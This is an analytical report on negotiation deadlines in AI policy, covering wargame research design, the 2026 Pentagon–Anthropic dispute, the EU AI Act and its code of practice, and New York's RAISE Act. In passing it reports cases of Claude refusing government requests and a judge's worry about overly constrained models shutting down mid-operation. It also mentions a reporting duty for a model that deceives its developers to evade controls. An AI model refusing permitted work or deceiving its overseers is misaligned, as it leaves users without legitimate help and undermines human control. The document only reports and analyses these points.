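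But even a hundred games can't show how often real agreements will fail, or whether more time would have prevented the failures, unless some groups get more time than others. None of the 43 games had a control group of this kind. Most players were also already interested in AI, and about half of the games took place in Britain.

Some of the patterns may reflect the players more than the governments they represented. The facilitators saw the Chinese government act at least as responsibly on safety as the American one, while a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust between the two governments. Most of the players came from Europe and the United States, and many were uncomfortable playing Chinese leaders. Chinese officials might have played both governments quite differently.

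### A test of time and information

A researcher could test whether haste and private information cause talks to fail by running a much simpler role-play many times. One person would play the developer and another the regulator in the dispute over testing. The researcher would randomly assign each pair a time limit of 15 or 60 minutes, and would give a report on the model's risks either to both players or only to the developer.

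Everyone should have the same time to read the briefing before the negotiation starts. Otherwise the players with less time to negotiate would also know less about the case. A deal should be possible in every version of the role-play, and players should earn more money for a better deal. The researcher would count how many pairs sign before time runs out, which doesn't require anyone to judge the outcome.

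The number of negotiations needed depends on how large an effect the researcher hopes to find. If a is the share of talks that succeed with the long clock, b is the share with the short clock and m is the average of the two, the number needed with each clock is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall in agreement from 80% to 60%, n is 82.

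| What the researcher wants to know | Negotiations in each of the four versions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Does the short clock reduce agreement overall? | 41 | 164 |
| Does it do so with shared data and with private data, taken separately? | 82 | 328 |
| Does sharing the data prevent the whole fall? | About 142 | About 568 |

The 43 reviewed games of Intelligence Rising are about a quarter of the smallest total, 164 games. Even if the facilitators had randomly assigned a short time limit to half of the 43, they would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%. At their pace of about 11 games a year, they would need more than 14 years to run 164.

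The 164 negotiations in the simpler role-play would take about 100 hours, plus time for briefings, compared with almost 200 hours for the 43 long games. The simpler role-play would need 328 people if everyone played once. Letting people play several times would reduce that number, but their results would not be independent, and the researcher would have to allow for that in the analysis.

A 20-percentage-point fall in agreement may be too much to expect. In the bargaining experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, a one-minute deadline reduced agreement by nine points, from 87% to 78%. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 279 negotiations under each time limit. The researcher should therefore start with a small trial to see how often pairs agree when they have an hour.

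The researcher would also need more negotiations if an AI referee judged whether the talks had succeeded. If the referee changed 15% of its rulings at random when it judged the same talks again, the 20-point fall would appear to be about 17 points, and the researcher would need about 124 negotiations with each clock instead of 82.

Most participants could be students, but some pairs should consist of officials and company lawyers. The researcher should randomly assign the time limits and the risk data within each group, so that a difference between students and professionals isn't mistaken for an effect of time. If the professionals reach agreement much more often than the students, a ministry should be careful about applying the students' results to its own talks.

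## Answering an ultimatum: the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms on military uses of AI. Anthropic refused, and nine months later the two sides had no contract and were still in court. The dispute is unusually well documented because Anthropic's lawsuits put three months of emails and draft terms before a judge.

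### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

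In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new Pentagon platform for Claude. The Pentagon now wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", with no other restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated the wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

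The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. An unnamed official said in WBHM's *Deadline looms as Anthropic rejects Pentagon demands it remove AI safeguards* that obeying the law is the user's responsibility. Michael later stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, the officers' objection is easy to understand.

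Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's best-known AI project, called Anthropic's limits on both uses reasonable (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*).

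The Pentagon also said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose, so the limits would have ruled out nothing it planned to do. The dispute was still difficult to settle because the two sides were arguing over who decides, which is harder to compromise on than a number of testing days. Hegseth's order covered every AI contract, so if Anthropic got an exception, other suppliers could ask for one too.

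Until February, neither side had much reason to hurry. If they failed to agree, Claude would stay in use under the existing terms, with both limits in force. That outcome suited Anthropic better than it suited the Pentagon. The Pentagon could improve its bargaining position only by making a failure to agree worse for Anthropic.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon's spokesman later put the deadline at 5:01.

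Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had traditionally used for foreign technology such as Huawei's. The designation would cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon and, as Hegseth described it, from everyone affiliated with it. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president compel companies to fill defence orders, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

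Losing the contract alone would hardly have hurt Anthropic. The contract was worth up to $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the company's $14 billion annual revenue. The designation was far more serious because many of Anthropic's other customers are also defence contractors. Anthropic later estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026.

How much pressure this put on Anthropic depended on how strongly it believed the threat. Suppose the designation would cost Anthropic $3 billion in revenue, and the company saw a 25% chance that Hegseth would impose it and the courts would let it stand. The expected loss from refusing would be $750 million, plus $100 million a year from the contract. If Anthropic were certain of the designation, the loss would be more than three times as large.

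There were good reasons for doubt. Claude was the only AI model in the Pentagon's classified systems, and a defence official told reporters "we need them and we need them now", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Elon Musk's xAI had signed a contract for classified work, but it was unclear whether its model could fully replace Claude, and the Pentagon was still in talks with OpenAI and Google.

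The two threats also undermined each other. Amodei pointed out that the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the Defense Production Act threat treated Claude as essential to it. By mentioning the Act, Hegseth revealed how much he would lose by carrying out the designation. The Act also gave Anthropic little reason to sign, because the company would lose the two limits whether it agreed or was compelled. If it refused, it could at least challenge the order in court and keep the trust of its staff.

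### The refusal and the designation

The Pentagon sent new contract wording on Wednesday night. Anthropic replied on Thursday that the new text made "virtually no progress" and came with legal language that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will. After three months of emails, the final three-day period left time for about one offer and one reply.

Amodei publicly refused a day before the deadline. He repeated his offer, made in earlier emails, to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported him in an open letter, writing that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". That fear would have weakened each company's position, because the Pentagon needed only one of them to accept.

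On Friday at 3:47 p.m., President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. If that was Washington time, he acted more than an hour before the deadline. Just over an hour after his post, Hegseth announced the designation and banned all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Both announcements gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude, while the ban on contractors took effect at once. The phase-out made the threat much easier to carry out because the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it looked for a replacement. Anthropic, however, began losing business immediately. Trump also threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during those six months.

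OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Amodei told his staff in a memo that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about the contract. The deal gave the Pentagon a firmer outside option, though not an immediate substitute. Insiders quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* thought rival models might need months to come close to Claude in warfare.

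### "Very close" on 4 March

The talks continued after the deadline. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about his latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Two days earlier, in his memo justifying the designation, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

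| Stage | Side | Without a deal | Outside option | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 to 23 February | Pentagon | Keeps Claude, with both limits | Other models, not yet in classified systems | Cannot put its new clause into effect |
| | Anthropic | Keeps its contract and both limits | Its other customers | Very little |
| 24 to 27 February | Pentagon | Loses Claude, or compels Anthropic to supply it | xAI under contract, OpenAI and Google in talks | Small, as Claude keeps working |
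| | Anthropic | Designation, or forced supply | Its other customers, some now under threat | Small until Friday, then possibly billions |
| 4 March | Pentagon | Keeps Claude until about the end of August | The OpenAI deal as well | Less time to replace Claude, during a war with Iran |
| | Anthropic | Designation and lost customers | A lawsuit | More customers leave each week |

By 4 March both sides had more to lose from waiting than in January, which may be why they were getting closer. Yet on 5 March Michael said on social media that there was no active negotiation. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed the talks.

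Also on 4 March, Anthropic received the letter designating it a supply-chain risk, and a news site published Amodei's internal memo, which accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. Either event could have ended the talks, but so could a remaining disagreement over the wording. Some people at Anthropic thought the two sides had been very close to a deal, according to Axios. But a source who knew Hegseth's thinking said there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use. Michael may therefore have been close to agreeing on a text that Hegseth, his boss, would have rejected.

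### What neither side could check

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic told the court that this was impossible and that once it hands over a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It said that to change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it. The government offered no evidence against this account.

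It then shifted its focus to the danger that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future version, which is harder to rule out. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too large and "opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware. But the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs. The argument justifies testing every supplier carefully, but to single out Anthropic, the Pentagon had to argue that it trusted the company less.

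Anthropic could not check how the military used Claude. The two limits were only written terms, with no technical means of enforcing them. Even if the Pentagon had signed them, Anthropic would have had to rely on the Pentagon's word or on whistleblowers to know whether it was complying. A signed agreement would still have given Anthropic something to cite if a breach came to light.

A dispute over one operation shows how little each side knew. The Pentagon claimed that someone at Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software company, about Claude's use in the raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei denied it and told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

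### Arguments that first appeared in court

Hegseth did not mention security flaws at the February meeting. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued on 9 March. Several of the government's arguments changed after that.

| Argument | Where the government first made it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation | Michael's memo of 2 March, which Anthropic saw only after suing | Michael repeated it on 17 March but left it out on 24 March, and the government later called it not its "true concern" |
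| Anthropic could hide flaws in a new version | The same memo, as a lesser point | It became the main argument |
| Anthropic demanded an approval role in operations | The same memo | Michael explained on 24 March that he meant the calls for exceptions |
| Amodei's leaked memo was hostile | Michael's declaration of 17 March | The judge noted that the leak came after the designation |
| Ordinary purchasing rules do not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor | A late court brief | The judge found rules that appeared to cover it |

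The judge thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding about interference if it had known. Correcting it might not have produced a deal, because the two sides would still have disagreed over who decides. But they could have spent February discussing how to test new versions, which is a technical problem with possible compromises. A company that faces an ultimatum should therefore ask for the reasons in writing before it answers.

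### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation and Trump's order to federal agencies. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

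Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, mostly favored Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included the post in which Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and the memo in which Michael complained about the company's hostility in the press. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before the designation.

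In Lin's view, the designation also broke the law it relied on. That law covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She took this to mean covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not do so. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company.

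Lin ruled for Anthropic on other points but rejected its claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case also mentions sabotage but ends with the words "otherwise manipulate". The majority held that manipulation does not require malice, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

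Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses a request at the wrong moment could lead to deaths even if its maker acted in good faith. But the known refusals at the Centers for Disease Control came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security users.

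The majority excused the lack of notice because the matter was urgent, noting that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the conflict between the rulings, but the courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection with its speech and thought he was responding to the failed negotiations. Hegseth could have had both motives. The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he threatened the designation if Anthropic refused his terms, and did so two days before Amodei publicly refused them. Lin's view better explains why the punishment extended to agencies and contractors that had nothing to do with the military,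 and why so much of the memo was about the press.

The difference matters to any company that receives an ultimatum. Anthropic might have avoided the punishment by refusing in private if Lin is right, but not if the D.C. Circuit is. Lin also read one government filing as conceding that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms on 27 February, because the Pentagon would still have feared hidden changes to the model. A company has no reason to accept an ultimatum if it will be punished either way.

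### The export controls of June

In June the government put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic. On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5 for the public. Three days later the Commerce Department required it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly check who was a foreign national. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

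In February the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with a loss on a fixed date, but the June order imposed one immediately and set no end date. Anthropic's revenue was by then running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If the two new models brought in a tenth of that, the 18 days cost Anthropic about $230 million, more than the Pentagon contract was worth. The loss may have been smaller, since customers could use older models in the meantime.

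The government also had a reason to settle, because it was working with Anthropic on cyber defence and the order had taken Mythos 5 away from American defenders too. Harris and Cho mention no concession by Anthropic. The controls may have ended because the company made concessions, because the government's worry passed, or because the order did more damage than the government had expected.

### The position in late November

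About eight months after the designation, the Pentagon told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets it keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider bans, and the government's central purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products after her March order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

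Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the designation, and Anthropic's annual revenue more than tripled between February and May. This suggests that refusing hurt the company's business less than it had feared. However, Lin's injunction was in force for much of that time, so the figures don't show how much damage the full punishment would have done.

### What the deadline achieved

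Anthropic never gave up the two limits, so the deadline did not get the Pentagon what it had asked for. The two sides made their reported progress five days after the deadline, rather than in the usual last-minute rush to agree, and by then Hegseth had already carried out his threat.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use products from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. The punishment of Anthropic may have made them more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, but xAI had signed before the deadline and Google was already negotiating. The Pentagon could also have replaced Claude without an ultimatum. Notice & Comment, a legal blog, points out that it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules, and Amodei had offered to help. The ultimatum made a public example of Anthropic, but it also led to two lawsuits and a hurried search for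 a replacement during a war.

Politics could explain the outcome as well as the deadline does. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disliked the company partly because it had not supported Trump. The rulings partly followed party lines. A Biden appointee ruled for Anthropic and two Trump appointees ruled against it, although Henderson, who dissented from the ruling against Anthropic, is also a Republican appointee. But the same administration gave Anthropic its contract in 2025 and discussed working with it on Mythos in April 2026, so political dislike did not always prevent a deal.

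Several people involved in the talks blamed the personalities, telling Axios that without Hegseth and Amodei, Claude would have become the military's default AI. Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex" the night before the deadline, which probably made agreement harder. Yet the two men wrote to each other politely for months, and the demand came from a policy that applied to every supplier.

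The two sides may also have disagreed on principle, which no deadline could settle. Both had taken their positions by January and still held them in November. The 4 March email is the best evidence against this explanation, since it suggests that the right wording might have satisfied both. It also suggests that haste was partly to blame, and that another week of talks would have been more useful than an ultimatum.

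One negotiation isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how the Pentagon treated a supplier that refused the same clause quietly, but Hegseth said in February that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns.

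## Bargaining against dates fixed in law: the European Union and New York

The Pentagon chose its own deadline and could have extended it. A date written into law is harder to move, since changing it usually takes another law. Which side the date favours depends on what rules apply if the negotiators don't agree in time. Legislators in the European Union and New York State have negotiated over AI both when failing to agree would mean no new rules and when it would mean strict ones.

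### The AI Act in December 2023

An EU law normally needs the approval of the elected Parliament and of the Council, which represents the national governments. The European Commission drafts the law and takes part in their joint sessions, called trilogues. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no rules for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots. Parliament later added a long list of requirements for them (Euronews, 2023). The final Act calls them general-purpose models.

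By autumn 2023 these duties were holding up the talks. On 10 November France, Germany and other large countries asked to drop the planned approach, and Parliament's negotiators walked out, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Startups such as France's Mistral feared that the Act would "kill" AI companies based in the EU. Only the startups knew what the rules would cost them, and they had reason to exaggerate that cost.

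Another meeting on 27 November made no progress. Spain, which held the Council's presidency and was negotiating for the governments, had proposed a gradual approach with stricter requirements for some models. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that France, Germany and Italy opposed it.

Without a deal there would have been no AI Act, so delay suited the governments and companies that wanted fewer rules. Parliament had less time because of the European elections in June 2024. The next Parliament could have taken up the proposal again, but with new negotiators and perhaps a different majority.

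The negotiators had slightly more time than they seemed to think. Spain wanted to finish by the end of the year, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, but no law required that. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, 96 days after the deal, and its last session before the elections ended on 25 April. At the same pace, Parliament could have approved a deal reached as late as 20 January before that session ended.

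The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. The negotiators worked through the night and settled the rules for general-purpose models before pausing at 1 p.m. on Thursday, Agence Europe reported. They still disagreed about how the police could use AI, and reached a full deal only late on Friday. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, put the total negotiating time at 37 hours.

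The result resembled Spain's gradual approach. With some exceptions, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations normally must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public, except for a short list of purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack.

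The default rule favoured the three governments, yet they accepted binding duties, partly because of the Council's voting rules. Blocking a law normally takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47%, but they still needed a fourth country.

On 30 January 2024 Germany announced that it would support the deal, which left France and Italy with about 28% of the EU's population. France then agreed after obtaining regular updates of the threshold for the stricter duties and a mention of business secrecy in the preamble, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. These were small gains for a country that had held up the whole law in November, but by then France had little hope of blocking it.

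The Act doesn't explain in detail how a developer should test for serious risks, or when a risk is too high. The legislators left that to a code of practice, which was due by 2 May 2025.

### The code of practice in 2025

The code is voluntary. A developer that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other developers have to show this another way.

The Commission's AI Office selected thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting and divided the participants into four working groups. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission. They included developers, companies that build products on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* put the number of participants at more than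 1,000.

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, but had not published a final version by 2 May. According to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), the AI Office attributed the delay to requests from all sides for more time to comment. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (2025) gave another reason: officials wanted to secure the support of the major AI companies while the US government was applying pressure.

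Missing the date had no immediate consequence. The duties for new general-purpose models would begin on 2 August 2025 with or without a code. If the code still wasn't ready by then, the Commission could issue common rules itself, but it couldn't fine developers until August 2026. The AI Office therefore had more to lose from a code that the largest developers refused to sign than from a late one, because a voluntary code without them would have been almost useless.

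The delay also hurt developers. King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the final version came out on 10 July, only three weeks before the duties began. A large company with a compliance department can prepare in three weeks much more easily than a small one can.

#### What changed in the safety chapter

The final safety chapter names four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. Early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights. The third draft moved these into a second category of risks, which a developer must address only if it finds them, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* explains.

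The drafters argued that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything its customers will do with it, so the companies that build the final products should be responsible for human rights violations. This is reasonable for a product like a hiring tool, which the developer may not know exists. But the developer may also not know that a customer is using the model for a cyberattack, and cyberattacks stayed on the main list. Human rights groups said the change downgraded fundamental rights.

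The second draft added obligations for developers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), so the drafts did not simply get weaker.

#### Access and influence

Developers had a channel of their own. After the third draft, the organisers offered developers and national governments dedicated workshops, while the chairs were still planning to invite civil society and other companies to additional ones. The European Commission itself described these arrangements in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

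It is harder to show that the workshops changed the text. The fundamental rights change was already in the third draft, so workshops held after that draft can't have caused it, although earlier contacts might have. Industry groups largely complained that the code was still too restrictive, while safety advocates and civil society groups complained that the drafters gave in to the companies too easily. These complaints don't prove that the code was balanced, since each side had a reason to complain whatever the text contained.

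The developers' main advantage may have been that the code needed their signatures. It would have failed if OpenAI and Google had refused to sign, but it would still have applied to the same models if every human rights group in Europe had rejected it. Holding as many workshops for those groups as for developers would not have removed this advantage.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act.

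### Postponing the duties for high-risk systems in 2026

The AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Under the original law, most duties for these systems would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The legislators had therefore reversed the default rule of 2023, so companies would now face strict duties if the legislators did nothing.

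In July 2025 the Commission was still refusing to "stop the clock" on the AI Act's deadlines. It had changed its mind by 19 November, when it proposed an "omnibus", a law that amends several parts of the Act at once. According to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the technical standards that tell companies how to meet their duties were late, and companies faced unclear oversight and higher costs than expected.

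Each institution would have faced a different outcome if the date had passed without a new law.

| Institution | What it would probably lose | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Its plan to simplify the rules, and some credibility if companies could not comply | A law in force on the date it had defended in July 2025 |
| Council | Time for national governments to organise their supervision | Little, unless a government wanted the duties at once |
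| Parliament | Relief for companies, and new bans it could get only through a deal | The high-risk duties on time, for the members who wanted them |

Members of Parliament who supported the original date could in principle have kept it by doing nothing. But they would then have had to defend a law that companies could not easily follow, which could have turned public opinion against the whole Act. The default therefore helped them only to the extent that they were willing to accept those consequences.

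#### How the positions moved

The Commission first proposed delaying the duties until it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The first round of trilogue talks, on 28 April 2026, ended without a deal, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026). HaystackID's *EU AI Act deal would delay high-risk rules to 2027* (2026) reports that the negotiators met again on 6 May and reached a deal at about 4:30 the next morning.

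The deal replaced the condition with fixed dates. Duties for stand-alone systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Companies got certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed, which applies even if the standards are ready earlier. The Commission lost its power to decide when the duties would start. The deal also banned "nudifier" apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

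The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. It took 81 days to get from the May deal to a law in force, because both institutions still had to approve the text and publish it. At that pace, a deal after 12 May would have been too late. When the talks failed on 28 April, the negotiators therefore had about two weeks left to reach a deal, although the duties were not due to apply for another three months.

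#### Why companies could expect an extension

Companies had to decide whether to prepare for August before they knew whether the date would hold. Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. If it prepares without official standards and the duties are then postponed, it wastes €1 million. If it waits and the duties begin on time, it loses €4 million in fines and missed sales. It should wait if it thinks the chance of a postponement is above 80%.

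Once the Commission had proposed a postponement, many firms may have bet on it and delayed their preparations. The more firms waited, the more disruptive the original date became, which gave legislators another reason to move it. In the earlier example of a launch worth up to $100 million, a developer that expected an extension acted from the start as though it already had one. Firms could have done the same here, though nobody has published figures on how many stopped preparing.

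Legislators didn't know how many companies were ready, either. A company that hadn't prepared could make the same complaint about cost as one that had tried to comply and found the rules impossible to follow. Legislators could more easily check whether standards were late, so late standards were a better argument for more time.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul six months later, and her response determined how much of it became law.

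New York's constitution sets the default rule in *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*. If the governor neither signs nor returns a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law. If she can't return it because the legislature has adjourned, it becomes law only if she signs it. If she vetoes a bill, the legislature needs two-thirds of each house to override her.

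Open States records that the governor formally received the bill on 9 December, so the ten days ended on 20 December. Lapowsky gives the same deadline in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, while Dayen, of The American Prospect, put it at 31 December. If the ten-day rule applied, Hochul could not stop the bill by ignoring it, so she had to veto it or negotiate.

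#### The governor's counter-offer

New York's governors can ask for "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislative leaders promise to change it afterwards. On the day the bill reached her, Hochul sent back a version with the entire text crossed out and replaced, almost word for word, with California's SB 53, a lighter law that was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up her message as "Take it or leave it."

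The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, could not accept this at first, and the talks seemed to reach a stalemate, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They had little to lose by holding out. One source told Lapowsky that the governor's version differed little from a veto, because California's law would bind the same companies anyway. But Hochul would have had to veto a bill that 84% of New Yorkers supported in one poll.

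They reached a compromise on 19 December, the day before the ten days ran out. The table compares the June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with press accounts of Hochul's proposal and the amended law.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal | Amended law of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
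| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Small models trained to copy a frontier model | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | No separate rule |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legislators got back the full 72-hour limit, but on fines for repeat violations they recovered only $2 million of the $29 million that Hochul had cut. They also won a new office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to write further rules. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the California law gives its agency no similar power. The new office could matter more than the fines, since it can require more reports without another vote.

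The win on reporting was smaller than it looks, because the list of incidents that developers must report also changed. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury", so a company might not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model until somebody was hurt. Developers do have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even before it causes harm, if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

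Some accounts overstate the December cuts. Cooley lists an annual audit and whistleblower protections among the parts the amendments removed, but the June text contains neither. The sponsors had dropped both before the vote, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains.

#### What the companies did

Bores gave early drafts to the leading AI companies in 2024, and some sent detailed comments. He told Transformer in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that others sent none and later spent money against the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobby group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills.

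In the week of Governor Hochul's counter-offer, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had the "gut reaction" that the advertisement had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson replied that donations did not influence government decisions. Opponents of the bill had held fundraisers for her, but so had Bores, whose event raised $250,000.

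Hochul also had a reason unrelated to donations for matching California's law. On 11 December President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, arguing that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. A law that matched California's was harder to attack on that ground. Tech:NYC (2025), the local industry group, praised the final version for reducing "patchwork policy". But according to Lapowsky's sources, the group had preferred some of the June wording to California's, so Hochul seems to have followed California more closely than the group had asked.

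#### A promise to weaken the law later

When Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, the default reversed. If the legislature did nothing, the stricter version would take effect 90 days later, including its ban on unsafe releases and fines of up to $30 million. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) had pointed out in June that no rule required legislators to pass the weaker amendments.

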